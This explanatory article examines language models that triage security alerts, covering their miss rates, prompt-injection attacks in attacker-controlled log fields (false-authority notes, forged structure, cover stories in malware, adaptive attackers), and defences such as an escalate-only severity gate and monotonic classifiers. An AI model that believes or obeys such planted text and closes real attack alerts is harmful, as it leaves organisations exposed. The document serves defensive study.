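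Khanna and colleagues then trained their own model on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks of the SOC's work. A second model estimated how likely each verdict was to be correct, so that the software could close only the alerts with the highest estimates. The SOC's analysts were comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed alerts were benign. The researchers chose a confidence threshold that met this target on the next two weeks of alerts, then tested it on the following week. In that test, only 90.8% of the closed alerts were benign, so about 92 of every 1,000 were malicious, compared with the 20 the analysts had accepted.

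Khanna and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's lower accuracy on the later alerts, and recommend regular monitoring and recalibration. In the same week, a simpler model without written reasoning kept its precision at 98.3% but closed only 22% of the benign alerts, while the main system closed 65%. CrowdStrike's summary of the research, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, lists the 65% under a heading of 98% precision and omits the drop to 90.8%.

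Security workers also report frequent mistakes by AI. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* covers a 2026 survey in which the training organisation SANS questioned 536 practitioners. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. The survey covers all kinds of security work, so many of these errors probably didn't involve closing alerts, and the results can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

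### What 98% accuracy leaves open

Vendors tend to publish a single figure for how often a model is right. CrowdStrike reports that its Charlotte AI triage product agreed with the company's own expert analysts on more than 98% of decisions, which one of its datasheets presents as "+98% accuracy". Even if accurate, such a figure does not measure how many attacks the model misses.

The garden-tool company has 1,000 alerts a week, of which 10 come from attacks. A model that is right 98% of the time makes 20 mistakes, which could fall in any of these ways:

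| Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts passed on | Accuracy | Recall over attack alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 98% | 100% |
| 5 of 10 | 15 of 990 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 98% | 0% |

The last model never passes on a real attack, yet has the same accuracy as the first. In general, let a be the accuracy and b the share of alerts that come from attacks. The model is wrong on a share 1 − a of all alerts. Even if every one of those mistakes is a closed attack alert, the share of attack alerts that it misses can be no more than

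(1 − a) / b,

or 100% if the result is larger than 1. When half of the alerts are attacks, 98% accuracy means that the model misses at most 4% of them. When a tenth are attacks, the limit is 20%. Once attacks make up 2% of alerts or less, 98% accuracy rules out nothing.

For the same reason, a model's accuracy can rise without the model improving. About 61% of the alerts in Khanna and colleagues' sample were malicious, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 67% of the whole sample. If it made errors at the same rates on the garden-tool company's alerts, it would correctly dismiss about 962 of the 990 harmless alerts and recognise about 5 of the 10 attack alerts. Its accuracy would be 97%, although it would still miss more than half of the attacks.

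In ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt judged about 93% of the 1,247 alerts correctly but dismissed 40% of the alerts from the attack. A buyer who wants to know how many attacks a product will miss should ask for its recall on attacks and the number of attacks in the test.

CrowdStrike's figure measures agreement with analysts, so a real attack that both the analyst and the model dismiss counts as a success.

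### Analysts dismiss real attacks too

In March 2023, attackers inserted malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a company that makes business phone software. Customers trusted 3CX and installed the altered app as an ordinary product. The security software SentinelOne detected it and, according to TechTarget, blocked it for about a week before the attack became public. Customers asked about the warnings on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to attribute them to a SentinelOne error. Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that the company's support team knew of the warnings during that week.

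3CX had looked into them. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email from the chief executive, Nick Galea, who said his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners. The scanners found nothing, so the team considered the alert a false positive, which he said was "not unusual for VoIP apps", meaning apps for internet calls. A second check a few days later gave the same result. The team made much the same mistake as the models in ALERT-BENCH, because it took a clean scan as evidence that the app was safe when the scan showed only that those scanners did not recognise the malicious code. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts.

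One well-known case cannot show how often analysts make this mistake. Neither Tsegai and colleagues nor Canale asked people to judge the same alerts, so their results do not show whether a model closes more real attacks than the analysts it would replace. Khanna and colleagues took the analysts' verdicts as the correct answers, so their results cannot be used to compare the two. A tired analyst with hundreds of alerts to read might do no better than Gemini 4.

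According to Fortinet, another security company, many of 3CX's customers took the alerts for false positives and told their security software to make exceptions for the app, often too broadly. The escalate-only rule would not have stopped them, because it restricts models and people wrote those exceptions.

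## How do attackers push a model towards a harmless verdict?

The attackers in those tests did not try to mislead the model, but real attackers can do so by writing text addressed to it in the log fields they control. Direct instructions to call an attack harmless now mostly fail. False claims about who wrote the text or what the activity is for work much more often, and defences usually reduce but do not eliminate their success.

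### Four kinds of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang tested prompt injection on synthetic logs of attacks such as database tampering, password guessing and scanning. They added text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious log, then asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested every combination of injected text, task and defence on 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones.

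The planted text came in four kinds. The first is a blunt command to ignore the model's instructions and call the entry harmless. The second is a claim of false authority, written as if by somebody in charge, like the forged administrator's note in the 02:14 user agent. The third is forged structure, which imitates the formatting around the log so that the model may mistake the attacker's words for an existing verdict. The fourth is a disguised command, which looks like encoded data.

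Blunt commands never led the model to label any of the 120 attacks benign, with or without a defence. Disguised commands failed in all three tasks. These failures also serve as a useful control, showing that the model could recognise such attacks when the planted text had no effect on it. False authority led the model to label 68% of the attacks benign when it had no defence.

Pandey and Bhujang then tried three defences. The first marks every field as untrusted data and tells the model so. The second adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases. The third marks the fields and restricts the output to a few fixed labels or sentences. The table shows how often attacks using the two more effective kinds of text succeeded.

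| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields marked | Marked and filtered | Marked, output restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

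Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as misled if it presented the planted text as true, left out the attack or ended with a verdict of harmless that the log contradicted. Without defences, forged structure misled 96% of the summaries. None of them carried an explicit "benign" label, so a SOC could not have found the misled ones by searching for that label.

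Restricting the output did not remove the effect, because the model reads the planted text before it chooses an answer. The forged note can still lead it to pick the harmless label. For labels under false authority, the restriction did worse than marking the fields alone, at 33% against 15%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has fewer answers to choose from, its deference to the false authority pushes more of its decisions towards "benign".

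On average, planted text succeeded in 26.6% of cases without defences and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because they cover four kinds of text, two of which almost never work, and an attacker has no reason to choose among them at random. Against restricted output, the most effective kind for each task still misled the model on 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

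The model, gpt-4o-mini, is a small, cheap and old one that OpenAI released in July 2024, and current models may give quite different figures. Pandey and Bhujang's own work shows that such results can become badly outdated. They also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, which predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time when there was no defence, but the real model's figure was zero.

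### The set-up changes the success rate

A larger benchmark produced much higher rates. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presented LogInject, a set of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain planted text. Against three production models with no added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. The average covers attacks with four different aims (hiding an attack, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output), so it is not the rate at which the models overlooked attacks.

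Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, a stricter prompt and checks on the output. Together these prevented 90.4% of the successful attacks and left a residual vulnerability of 8.4%. Filters that examine one log entry at a time can miss text that an attacker has spread over several entries, and attacks of that type succeeded 76.4% of the time.

A residual rate of 8.4% may sound tolerable, but an attacker can send more than one request. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

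1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 8.4%, eight independent tries give the attacker about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent. If one text fails to change the model's verdict, the next may well fail too, so the true figure could be much lower.

The wording of the defender's request can affect an attack's success as much as the choice of model. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima tested an agent that investigates a compromised Windows computer, on which the attacker has left a false order from an administrator. He tried four versions of the analyst's request on each of four models, with 50 trials per pairing. With the most formal version, which set out the steps and required an answer in a fixed format, the attack succeeded in 12% of trials on one model and never on the other three. With more casual requests, it succeeded in up to 100% of trials on Qwen3-235B and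 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This seems to contradict Pandey and Bhujang's finding on restricted output. But they restricted the output after the model had generated its answer, whereas Nakajima's formal request described the task and format together before the model began. The request also contained a sample answer marked suspicious, which may have nudged the models towards the right verdict. A SOC has good reason to ask for a fixed format, but these results don't show that the format alone provides the protection.

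The amount of surrounding data matters too. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models on summarising web logs, with text planted in a user agent. An attack counted as successful if it changed the summary as the attacker wanted, for example by telling analysts to report to the attacker's email address. When the software searched 10 logs, including one planted entry, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 50 logs it never succeeded, although the planted entry still reached the model every time. The success rate over all 2,250 runs was 16.1%.

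Triage resembles the smaller set because the model usually reads one alert and a handful of related records, and an attacker may have written text in several of them.

### Attackers who try again

Most of these tests used text fixed in advance. Canale compared fixed text with an attacker that adapts, in the same simulated company as before. His fixed text was a set of instruction-like phrases, and he ran each case with and without them. In the harshest version, the phrases filled every field that the attacker could write in the attack's own events. They caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close one case and to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. They caused Gemini 4 to close none, and sometimes to judge the case more severely. A SOC that tested only with fixed text might conclude that prompt injection was no longer a problem.

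The adaptive attacker was a language model. It wrote text for fields that an attacker legitimately controls, such as the name of its own program or the reason given for using emergency access. It then received only the triage model's verdict and tried again if the case was still open.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without planted text | 19 | 4 |
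| Cases left for the attacker | 27 | 24 |
| Of those, closed after one try | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four tries | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight tries | 56% | not tested |

The attacker's successes add to the mistakes that the model makes anyway. If the model closes a share m of attacks unaided, and planted text closes a share q of the rest, the total share closed is

m + (1 − m)q.

This comes to 74% (34 of 46 cases) for flash-lite and 29% (8 of 28) for Gemini 4. The stronger model resisted much better, and further tries did not help the attacker, but the number of cases the model closed still doubled.

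The samples are small, and 17% of 24 cases is only four. Chance may also explain part of flash-lite's rise from 22% to 56%. In the test with fixed text, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the phrases. If every such change favoured the attacker, eight independent tries would close 57% of cases by chance alone. An alert closed by chance is still a success for the attacker, but the 56% is weak evidence that flash-lite's attacker learned from its failures.

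The test may understate the danger because the attacking model was flash-lite, the weaker of the two, and Canale's budget limited it to four tries against Gemini 4. But the attacker could see how the model judged an alert, an advantage that an outsider rarely has against a SOC. Text written for one model can still work on another. Canale replayed the attacker's text against a small model he had trained on his own alerts. Of 34 cases, this model closed 5 without planted text and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of the texts written for the other models.

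Repeated attempts also risk exposing the attacker. More than 80% of the attempts against each model led it to classify the case as malicious, so a SOC that connected those alerts could notice somebody experimenting with its triage.

The texts that succeeded were cover stories rather than orders to the model. They presented the activity as approved maintenance, a routine check or work requested through a ticket.

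Cover stories also work in malware files. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) added a false product description to malicious Windows programs, in a part of the file that never runs. The description presented the program as a security tool, a convenient disguise because real security tools also watch other programs and resist removal. The programs behaved as before, and the suspicious evidence remained visible to the model.

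Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 35 of the 50 unaltered programs as malicious. With the cover story added, it called 30 of those 35 benign. Direct commands in the same place changed none of the verdicts to benign. The cover story also changed the verdicts on 16 of 40 Linux programs. Choi and colleagues used one prepared approach and queried the model once per file, so the attack did not depend on its feedback.

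GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but the cover story lowered their severity ratings and confidence even when they still classified the program as malicious. A SOC that handles alerts in order of severity would review a lower-rated alert later, and that delay may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Why marking text as data does not stop a lie

Canale prompted the model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. A model can follow that rule exactly and still accept a false but innocent explanation for suspicious activity when a field contains one.

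A model can err by obeying planted text or by believing it. Marking the text as data helps with the first error. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, planted text in programs that models examined with analysis tools. The models proposed the attacker's unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases when the text was mixed in with everything else, and in 15 when the software displayed it only as data. But a model can still believe a cover story that is marked as data, because the story offers a supposed fact rather than requesting an action, and the model's job is to draw conclusions from facts.

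The 02:14 request includes a cover story that names a testing firm and a job number. The model cannot ignore the field containing this story, because the same field contains the Log4j lookup, which is the main evidence of an attack. It has to treat the text as a record of what was sent without assuming that the story is true. Labelling the field "untrusted" does not specify how much weight to give the claim, and real testers have made similar, true claims in the company's other alerts.

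A record that the attacker cannot write, such as the company's own schedule of tests, would settle the matter. The schedule would also need to list the testers' addresses, since an attacker could name a firm that really was testing that week. The background that Canale gave the model included no register of approved work, so the model could not check whether a ticket existed.

Telling a model to be sceptical helps only partly. Choi and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to verify the claims in the file. This roughly halved the number of malicious programs that Gemini called benign, but 42.9% of them still got through.

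Requiring several pieces of evidence can also fail if they all come from the attacker. Santos-Grueiro had models combine the output of three analysis tools, each of which displayed the same planted claim or claims with a common origin. A check that counted supporting records accepted the false claim in all 32 cases. When the check grouped records by origin and counted each group once, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 claims that had proper support.

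The garden-tool company could easily make the same mistake. A firewall, a proxy and the web server may each log the user agent from the 02:14 request. A model may then find the testing firm's name in all three logs, but each log records the same claim from the same unknown sender.

### Malware with messages for AI tools

Malware authors have begun to include text aimed at AI analysts, but there is little public evidence that this works. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a Windows program called Skynet that was uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program contained a blunt command for AI analysts to abandon the analysis and report that they had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command. Parts of the program were unfinished, and it may have been an experiment.

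In another case, the security company Koi found a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that posed as an extension to a popular programming tool. The attacker had included a sentence, never executed, telling any AI reader to forget what it knew and assuring it that the code was legitimate. Koi had trained its scanner to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and the scanner flagged the package because of this sentence.

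Later samples try to stop the analysis instead of changing the verdict. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that SentinelLABS links with high confidence to North Korean activity. The backdoor carries 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions, full disks and failed operations. They are meant to make a model treat its own tools as broken and either give up or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS reported no test of whether the messages work on any model. The report also mentions leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware, which included text meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

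Other attackers try to use a model's safety training to make it refuse. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of spyware that opens with forbidden text. According to that analysis, the trick can work on weak systems that pass the start of a file to a model without separating it from their instructions. The model may then refuse or reach a verdict before it gets to the malicious code. Fixed detection rules still work on the file.

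Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, likewise treats denial of analysis as a separate aim from suppressing detections. A SOC that tests its defences by counting only false "benign" verdicts would record a refusal as a success for the defender, even if the software then dropped the alert.

None of these samples shows an attacker defeating a model in a working SOC. They were easy to recognise because they addressed the model openly. A good cover story would look like an ordinary product description or maintenance note, so researchers who search for suspicious instructions would probably miss it. The known samples may therefore not represent what attackers are doing.

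### What it means to rely on the verdict

If a SOC lets a model's "benign" verdict close an alert, the sender of the logged text has some influence over whether anyone looks at the alert. Better models and defences reduce that influence, but how much remains depends partly on the attacker's skill and effort, which the SOC cannot control or measure in advance.

A miss rate from ordinary attacks is therefore not enough to judge such a design. A product can score perfectly against a fixed list of commands and still fail against a simple lie, so a buyer should ask the vendor for results against an attacker that adapts, and for the number of tries that attacker had.

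Planted text can also cause a model to make the same mistake on several alerts from one attack. If the model closes the first alert through an ordinary error, an analyst may still learn of the attack from a second alert based on different evidence. But if the attacker plants the same cover story in every available field, the model may close both alerts for the same reason.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model be allowed to advise inaction only on explicit evidence that software can check. Santos-Grueiro's results add the condition that the evidence should originate outside the attacker's control. An entry in the company's test schedule could meet both requirements, but a job number in a user agent meets neither until somebody looks it up.

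Even when a person decides whether to close an alert, the decision can still depend on the model, because the analyst may read only the model's summary. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text corrupted summaries more often than any other output.

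## What does the escalate-only rule guarantee, and where does the guarantee end?

A SOC that adopts the escalate-only rule accepts that attackers will sometimes fool its model, and limits what a fooled model can do. The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. A detection rule fires on the log record, and software creates an alert with a severity, before the model reads anything.
2. The model can move the alert's severity only upwards, and cannot change its status or disposition.
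3. No other program lowers or closes the alert because of something the model wrote.

If all three hold, no text in the record, however persuasive, can cause the model to lower the alert below its severity floor.

The gate keeps the higher of the rule's severity and the model's answer, so the model can't lower an alert below the rule's severity. This holds even if a cover story misleads the model, the model searches for the wrong machine name, or an attacker controls the server it runs on. A SOC that relies on the gate therefore doesn't have to guess how often planted text will fool its model.

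The gate also keeps the model's honest mistakes from closing alerts. When Canale let Gemini 4 close alerts in his simulated company, it closed those for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, though nobody was trying to mislead it. If the same answers had gone through the gate, all 39 attacks would have kept their alerts, but so would about 33 false positives a day.

The SOC still has to trust the software that runs the detection rules, the gate and the permission system, but these are ordinary programs that a tester can check. The escalate-only rule guarantees only that every alert that would have been open without a model stays open, so it does not help with an attack that the SOC would have missed anyway.

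### When no detection rule fires

Detection rules are much better at finding the attacks their authors had in mind than other attacks. Canale finalized his rules and their exceptions after writing 16 types of attack, then added ten more types. The tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of the first 16 types and 22% of attacks of the new ones. A more elaborate method, which passes risk between linked people, devices and services, detected 97% and 30%, respectively.

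The new types may also have been harder to detect, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the tuned rules raised no alert for most of the new attacks, so a severity floor had no alert to protect.

An attacker can also avoid a rule that covers the right attack. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 public Sigma rules that watch for suspicious programs starting on Windows computers. For each rule, they tried to trigger it by reproducing the behaviour it describes, then looked for a differently written command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any new one. They evaded 110 of the rules completely and 19 partly, or 44% overall. Another 12 were broken and did not detect what they were meant to. The rules date from February 2021 and contributors revise the collection constantly, but the researchers consider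 the problem inherent because no rule writer can foresee every way of writing a command.

Missing logs have the same effect as missing rules. When Canale removed the logs of running programs from his simulation, the recall of his scoring program fell from 72% to 28%.

The guarantee also depends on the order of the steps. If a SOC uses a model to clean up logs or discard noise before the detection rules run, planted text can lead the model to remove the record that would have triggered a rule. The "suppress" step in Mandal's pipeline, which drops a group of signals as noise, shows how easily a design can give a model this power at an early stage.

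A SOC can narrow these gaps by writing the missing rules. In Canale's tests, some large data thefts left traces in only one log, and every method that kept false positives manageable missed them. He then added a baseline of how much data each account normally reads from each table at each hour, and a similar one for copying between sites. The baselines caught 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false positives. But he wrote them after seeing the gap, so the result doesn't show how a SOC would find gaps it hasn't noticed.

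Another option is a second detector that can only add alerts. Uetz and colleagues built one called AMIDES, which runs alongside the unchanged rules, learns what they look for, and flags similar events that match none of them. On four weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users, AMIDES caught 70% of 512 evasions that the researchers had written, with no false alerts. A language model can similarly read logs on which no rule fired and open its own alerts. An attacker may manipulate the model into not opening an alert, though, and the escalate-only rule doesn't prevent that.

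### When another program can close the alert

The gate controls only what passes through it. If the model's tools run under the same account as a script that closes duplicate alerts, an attacker who gains control of the model may be able to close alerts directly. The second premise, that the model can affect alerts only through the gate, would then be false even if the SOC's `max` line is correct.

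A less obvious problem arises when a separate program can also close alerts. In Microsoft's security product for email, an automated investigation that finds no threat resolves the related alerts, and an incident resolves once all its alerts have. A SOC might let its model start these investigations because requesting more checks looks harmless. If the model can also choose what the investigation examines, it may be able to get an alert closed without writing to the status field.

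To find these routes, a SOC can list every account and automation that can close, hide or downgrade an alert, then check which of them use anything the model writes. To catch what the list misses, software can go through the detection engine's own record of which rules fired each day and check that every resulting alert is still open at or above its floor, unless a named person or a reviewed exception closed or lowered it.

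This check takes very little compute, but somebody has to keep the list of permitted closers up to date and investigate each mismatch, which takes more effort in a SOC with many automations. The check can also take up to a day to find a wrongly closed alert, so it can supplement separate accounts but not replace them.

### Evidence that can only count against a file

Malware detection had a similar problem with cover stories before anyone used language models for triage. In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding harmless text from a video game to known malware could make Cylance, a machine-learning antivirus product, classify it as benign. According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, Cylance's products appeared to give special treatment to files associated with that game.

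The CERT Coordination Center, in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), reported that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, or 50% by Cylance's own count. It did not require attackers to rewrite the malware. Cylance issued a patch that removed the features most open to tampering, but the center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining ones. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

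The attack works when a classifier lets harmless evidence cancel malicious evidence. For example, a much simpler classifier might add up points and label a file malicious at 3 or more. Code that steals passwords scores 5, and each string typical of a popular game scores −1. With three game strings attached, the malware scores 2 and passes, although it still steals passwords.

A monotonic classifier rules this out. Describe a file by a list of features x, with 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent. The classifier f is monotonic if

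x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′),

so adding features can never lower the score. In the points example, this means banning negative points. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained such a classifier on more than a million programs. They first asked which features an attacker could change cheaply. A malware author can easily import extra library functions, for instance, but can't easily remove a function that the malware uses. The researchers dropped features that attackers could change in either direction, such as the network addresses that a program contacts.

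The resulting classifier detected 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with all the features, which the researchers described as the trade-off for security. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applied the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so malware cannot lower it with a long record of innocent activity.

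Microsoft added monotonic classifiers to its antivirus product in late 2018. They detected less malware overall than the ordinary classifiers, so the company ran both kinds together. One of the monotonic classifiers blocked malware that the other protections missed on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

Later research has strengthened the theory and reduced the loss in detection performance. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every classifier that is robust against a given set of changes can be represented as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested monotonic and ordinary detectors on a dataset of 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. Their strongest attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives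 each detector's F1 score when it is not under attack. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Evaded by strongest attack, ordinary | Evaded by strongest attack, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
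| MalSets, the researchers' design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets examines each feature of an app separately. On each of its internal measures, it keeps the strongest evidence instead of adding all the evidence up, so harmless code cannot dilute that evidence. The monotonic version still loses a fifth of its F1 score but does slightly better than the ordinary neural network in the table.

Herzog and colleagues also tried making only the last layer of the neural network monotonic. The strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added code could weaken the evidence before it reached that layer. A SOC would make a similar mistake if it let the model influence the severity that the `max` line uses as its floor, for example by recalculating "rule severity" from a risk score that includes the model's verdict.

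### Limiting the answer or the model

A monotonic classifier limits how added evidence can affect a score, while the escalate-only rule lets the model give any answer but limits what that answer can do to the alert. The rule is much easier to apply because it works with any model and needs no training, but it protects less.

The detection rule rates the 02:14 request to the garden-tool company as high. The model might rate the same request critical because of the outgoing connection, but benign when the user agent contains a cover story. The gate would then keep the alert at high, but the attacker would still have prevented a promotion to critical. If the model itself were monotonic, the added text could not have lowered its rating, and the alert would have gone to critical.

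The escalate-only rule therefore protects the alerts that the detection rules produce, but not what the model adds. An attacker who fools the model every time can prevent all of its promotions and findings, leaving the SOC with only the rule-based alerts it had before it bought the model.

Language models are not monotonic, as the success of cover stories shows. A SOC could borrow part of MalSets' approach by running the model on each log record separately and keeping the highest rating. An attacker then couldn't lower the result by adding innocent-looking records. However, text inside a record could still change that record's rating, and the model couldn't use the connection between records, which made the 02:14 request critical. The SOC could add another call with all the records together and keep the highest rating overall. This would require more calls and probably cause more needless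 promotions, and the malware results don't show how well it would work on alerts.

Detection rules are not always monotonic either, since an attacker can sometimes add text that matches an exclusion. If the garden-tool company had excluded requests whose user agent names its testing firm, the cover story would have suppressed the alert before any model read it. Rule authors can prevent this by basing exclusions only on data that outsiders cannot write, such as the tester's registered account. Logs often lack such data, so some false positives will remain.

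Monotonicity also does not protect against an attacker who removes suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones, a case that Herzog and colleagues did not test. Uetz and colleagues wrote the equivalent evasions for detection rules, in which the attacker changes the part of the attack that the rule looks for, so the rule raises no alert.

### Grouped under a harmless incident

Even when all three premises hold, an attack can raise an alert that stays open at its full severity but that no analyst examines properly. This can happen because analysts often work on incidents, which are sets of alerts that software has grouped as related. In Microsoft's Defender portal, resolving an incident also resolves all the active alerts linked to it, so an analyst can close an alert without opening it.

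The portal groups alerts into incidents using logic that Microsoft does not publish in full. It may later merge two incidents by moving the alerts from one into the other and closing the empty one. Microsoft lists shared attacker addresses, similar attack patterns, and alerts from the same user or device among the possible reasons for merging. An attacker has some control over several of these.

Suppose hired testers are probing the garden-tool company's web server on the night of the 02:14 request. The software groups all the alerts from that server into one incident. In the morning, an analyst recognises the testers' address on the first few alerts, marks the incident as expected activity and resolves it. This also closes the attack alert, without anyone having to fool a model.

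A model that can assign alerts to incidents could cause the same outcome. Grouping doesn't change any alert's severity or status, but it determines which alerts will close together. A SOC that wants the full benefit of the escalate-only rule should therefore forbid the model to group alerts from detection rules, or let it only suggest groups.

Microsoft's portal already has some safeguards. By default, an incident takes the highest severity among its alerts, so harmless alerts do not lower the incident's severity, although an analyst can change it by hand. The software also does not merge an open incident into a closed one, and a preview feature lets users exclude chosen detection rules from grouping. A SOC can also require a separate disposition for every high or critical alert before anyone can resolve the incident.

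These measures use up some of the time that grouping saves. For every attack it detected, Canale's recommended pipeline produced 4.3 files for an analyst to open, each containing one day's alerts about one person, device or service. At a realistic rate of attacks, he expected harmless files to fill the analysts' day unless software merged related alerts. Most SOCs will therefore want to keep grouping and require separate decisions only for their most serious alerts.

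### Closed on a reassuring summary

The escalate-only program shown earlier saves even a "benign" answer as a note on the alert. The analyst, who has the authority to close alerts, sees the note and may close the alert because of that one word. Permission to "add findings" carries the same risk, because a finding that identifies the sender as an authorised tester is an argument for closing the alert.

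In one of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, planted text led the model to summarise a log of an obvious database attack as "routine application traffic". They recommend that the display show which log field each piece of information came from, and that the model cite specific fields to support any benign judgement. An analyst could then see that the words "authorised tester" came from the user agent, which the sender wrote. These changes add a little reading to each alert and don't help an analyst who skips the citations.

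A stricter display would apply the escalate-only rule to what the analyst sees as well. It would first show the detection rule's name and the record that triggered it, then the model's evidence of an attack. It would hide any reasons the model gave for treating the alert as harmless until the analyst had recorded a judgement. Software cannot reliably separate incriminating statements from reassuring ones in free text, so the SOC would have to limit the model to fixed kinds of findings, such as "outgoing connection to the address in the request".

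This closes most of the gap, but it also removes the model's quick, correct explanations of benign triggers. Many alerts are benign triggers, and explaining them is probably the most useful thing a model can do for a tired analyst. A SOC could restrict the strict display to high and critical alerts. It could also test its analysts by occasionally inserting a simulated attack with a misleading summary and counting how many analysts close it.

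### Silenced by a later change to the rules

A model's mistakes can also prevent future alerts. Suppose that over two months the model notes "benign, authorised tester" on 40 of the garden-tool company's alerts, usually correctly. An engineer who wants to quieten a noisy rule reads the notes and excludes from it all requests that name the testing firm. This does not break the escalate-only restriction, because a person made the change. An attacker can then avoid that rule's alerts by including the firm's name in a request.

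Some products learn from analysts' past verdicts without an engineer's involvement. Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts* explains that Cortex XDR compares new incidents with ones that analysts resolved as true or false positives, and that this comparison affects how it handles and scores the new incidents. Microsoft also uses analysts' classifications to help tune its detection. If an analyst marks a real attack as a false positive because of a misleading summary, the product may treat the next similar attack as less serious.

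Monotonic malware classifiers have the same weakness. Incer and colleagues assume that the attacker has not influenced the training data, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity does not prevent such poisoning.

A SOC can hardly do without exceptions. Before tuning, one set of Canale's rules produced about 4,310 false positives a day. He then used software to learn, from a 12-hour period, which rules fired on harmless activity by particular people and devices, and to suppress those combinations. False positives fell to 62 a day, but recall over attacks also fell, from 69% to 60%. Few SOCs would refuse that tradeoff, but it means that exceptions can hide some attacks even when nobody has manipulated the exceptions.

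To keep the model's errors out of the rules, the SOC can require evidence for each exception from a source that neither the model nor an outsider wrote, such as the testing firm's signed contract and registered addresses. An engineer can replay old attack alerts through the changed rule and give the exception an expiry date. The SOC can also log every event the exception silences and have someone read a sample. With these safeguards, each exception takes longer to approve, and the noise continues in the meantime. The noise also returns whenever an exception expires before anyone renews it.

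### Left unread

An open alert helps only if somebody looks at it. The default queue in Microsoft's portal shows incidents from the last week with a severity of low or above. An informational incident stays open but doesn't appear there, and a more serious one also disappears from the default queue if nobody reaches it within a week.

A severity floor does not fix an alert's place in the queue either, because many alerts share the same severity. The Microsoft blog post *Introducing AI-powered incident prioritization in Microsoft Defender* (agharib, 2026) gives this as the reason for a new score that helps analysts choose among them. A machine-learning system rates each incident from 0 to 100 based on its severity and other information, such as the importance of the affected machine and how rare the alert is. If a SOC sorts its queue by such a score and its language model can lower the score,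 the model can move an alert far down the queue without changing its severity, so the score needs its own floor. An attacker may also push an alert down the queue by tricking the model into promoting others.

The SOC can instead require an analyst to open every high or critical alert from a detection rule within a set time, such as 24 hours, and automatically warn the shift leader when one is overdue. For lower-level alerts, analysts can read a random sample each week to learn what they are missing.

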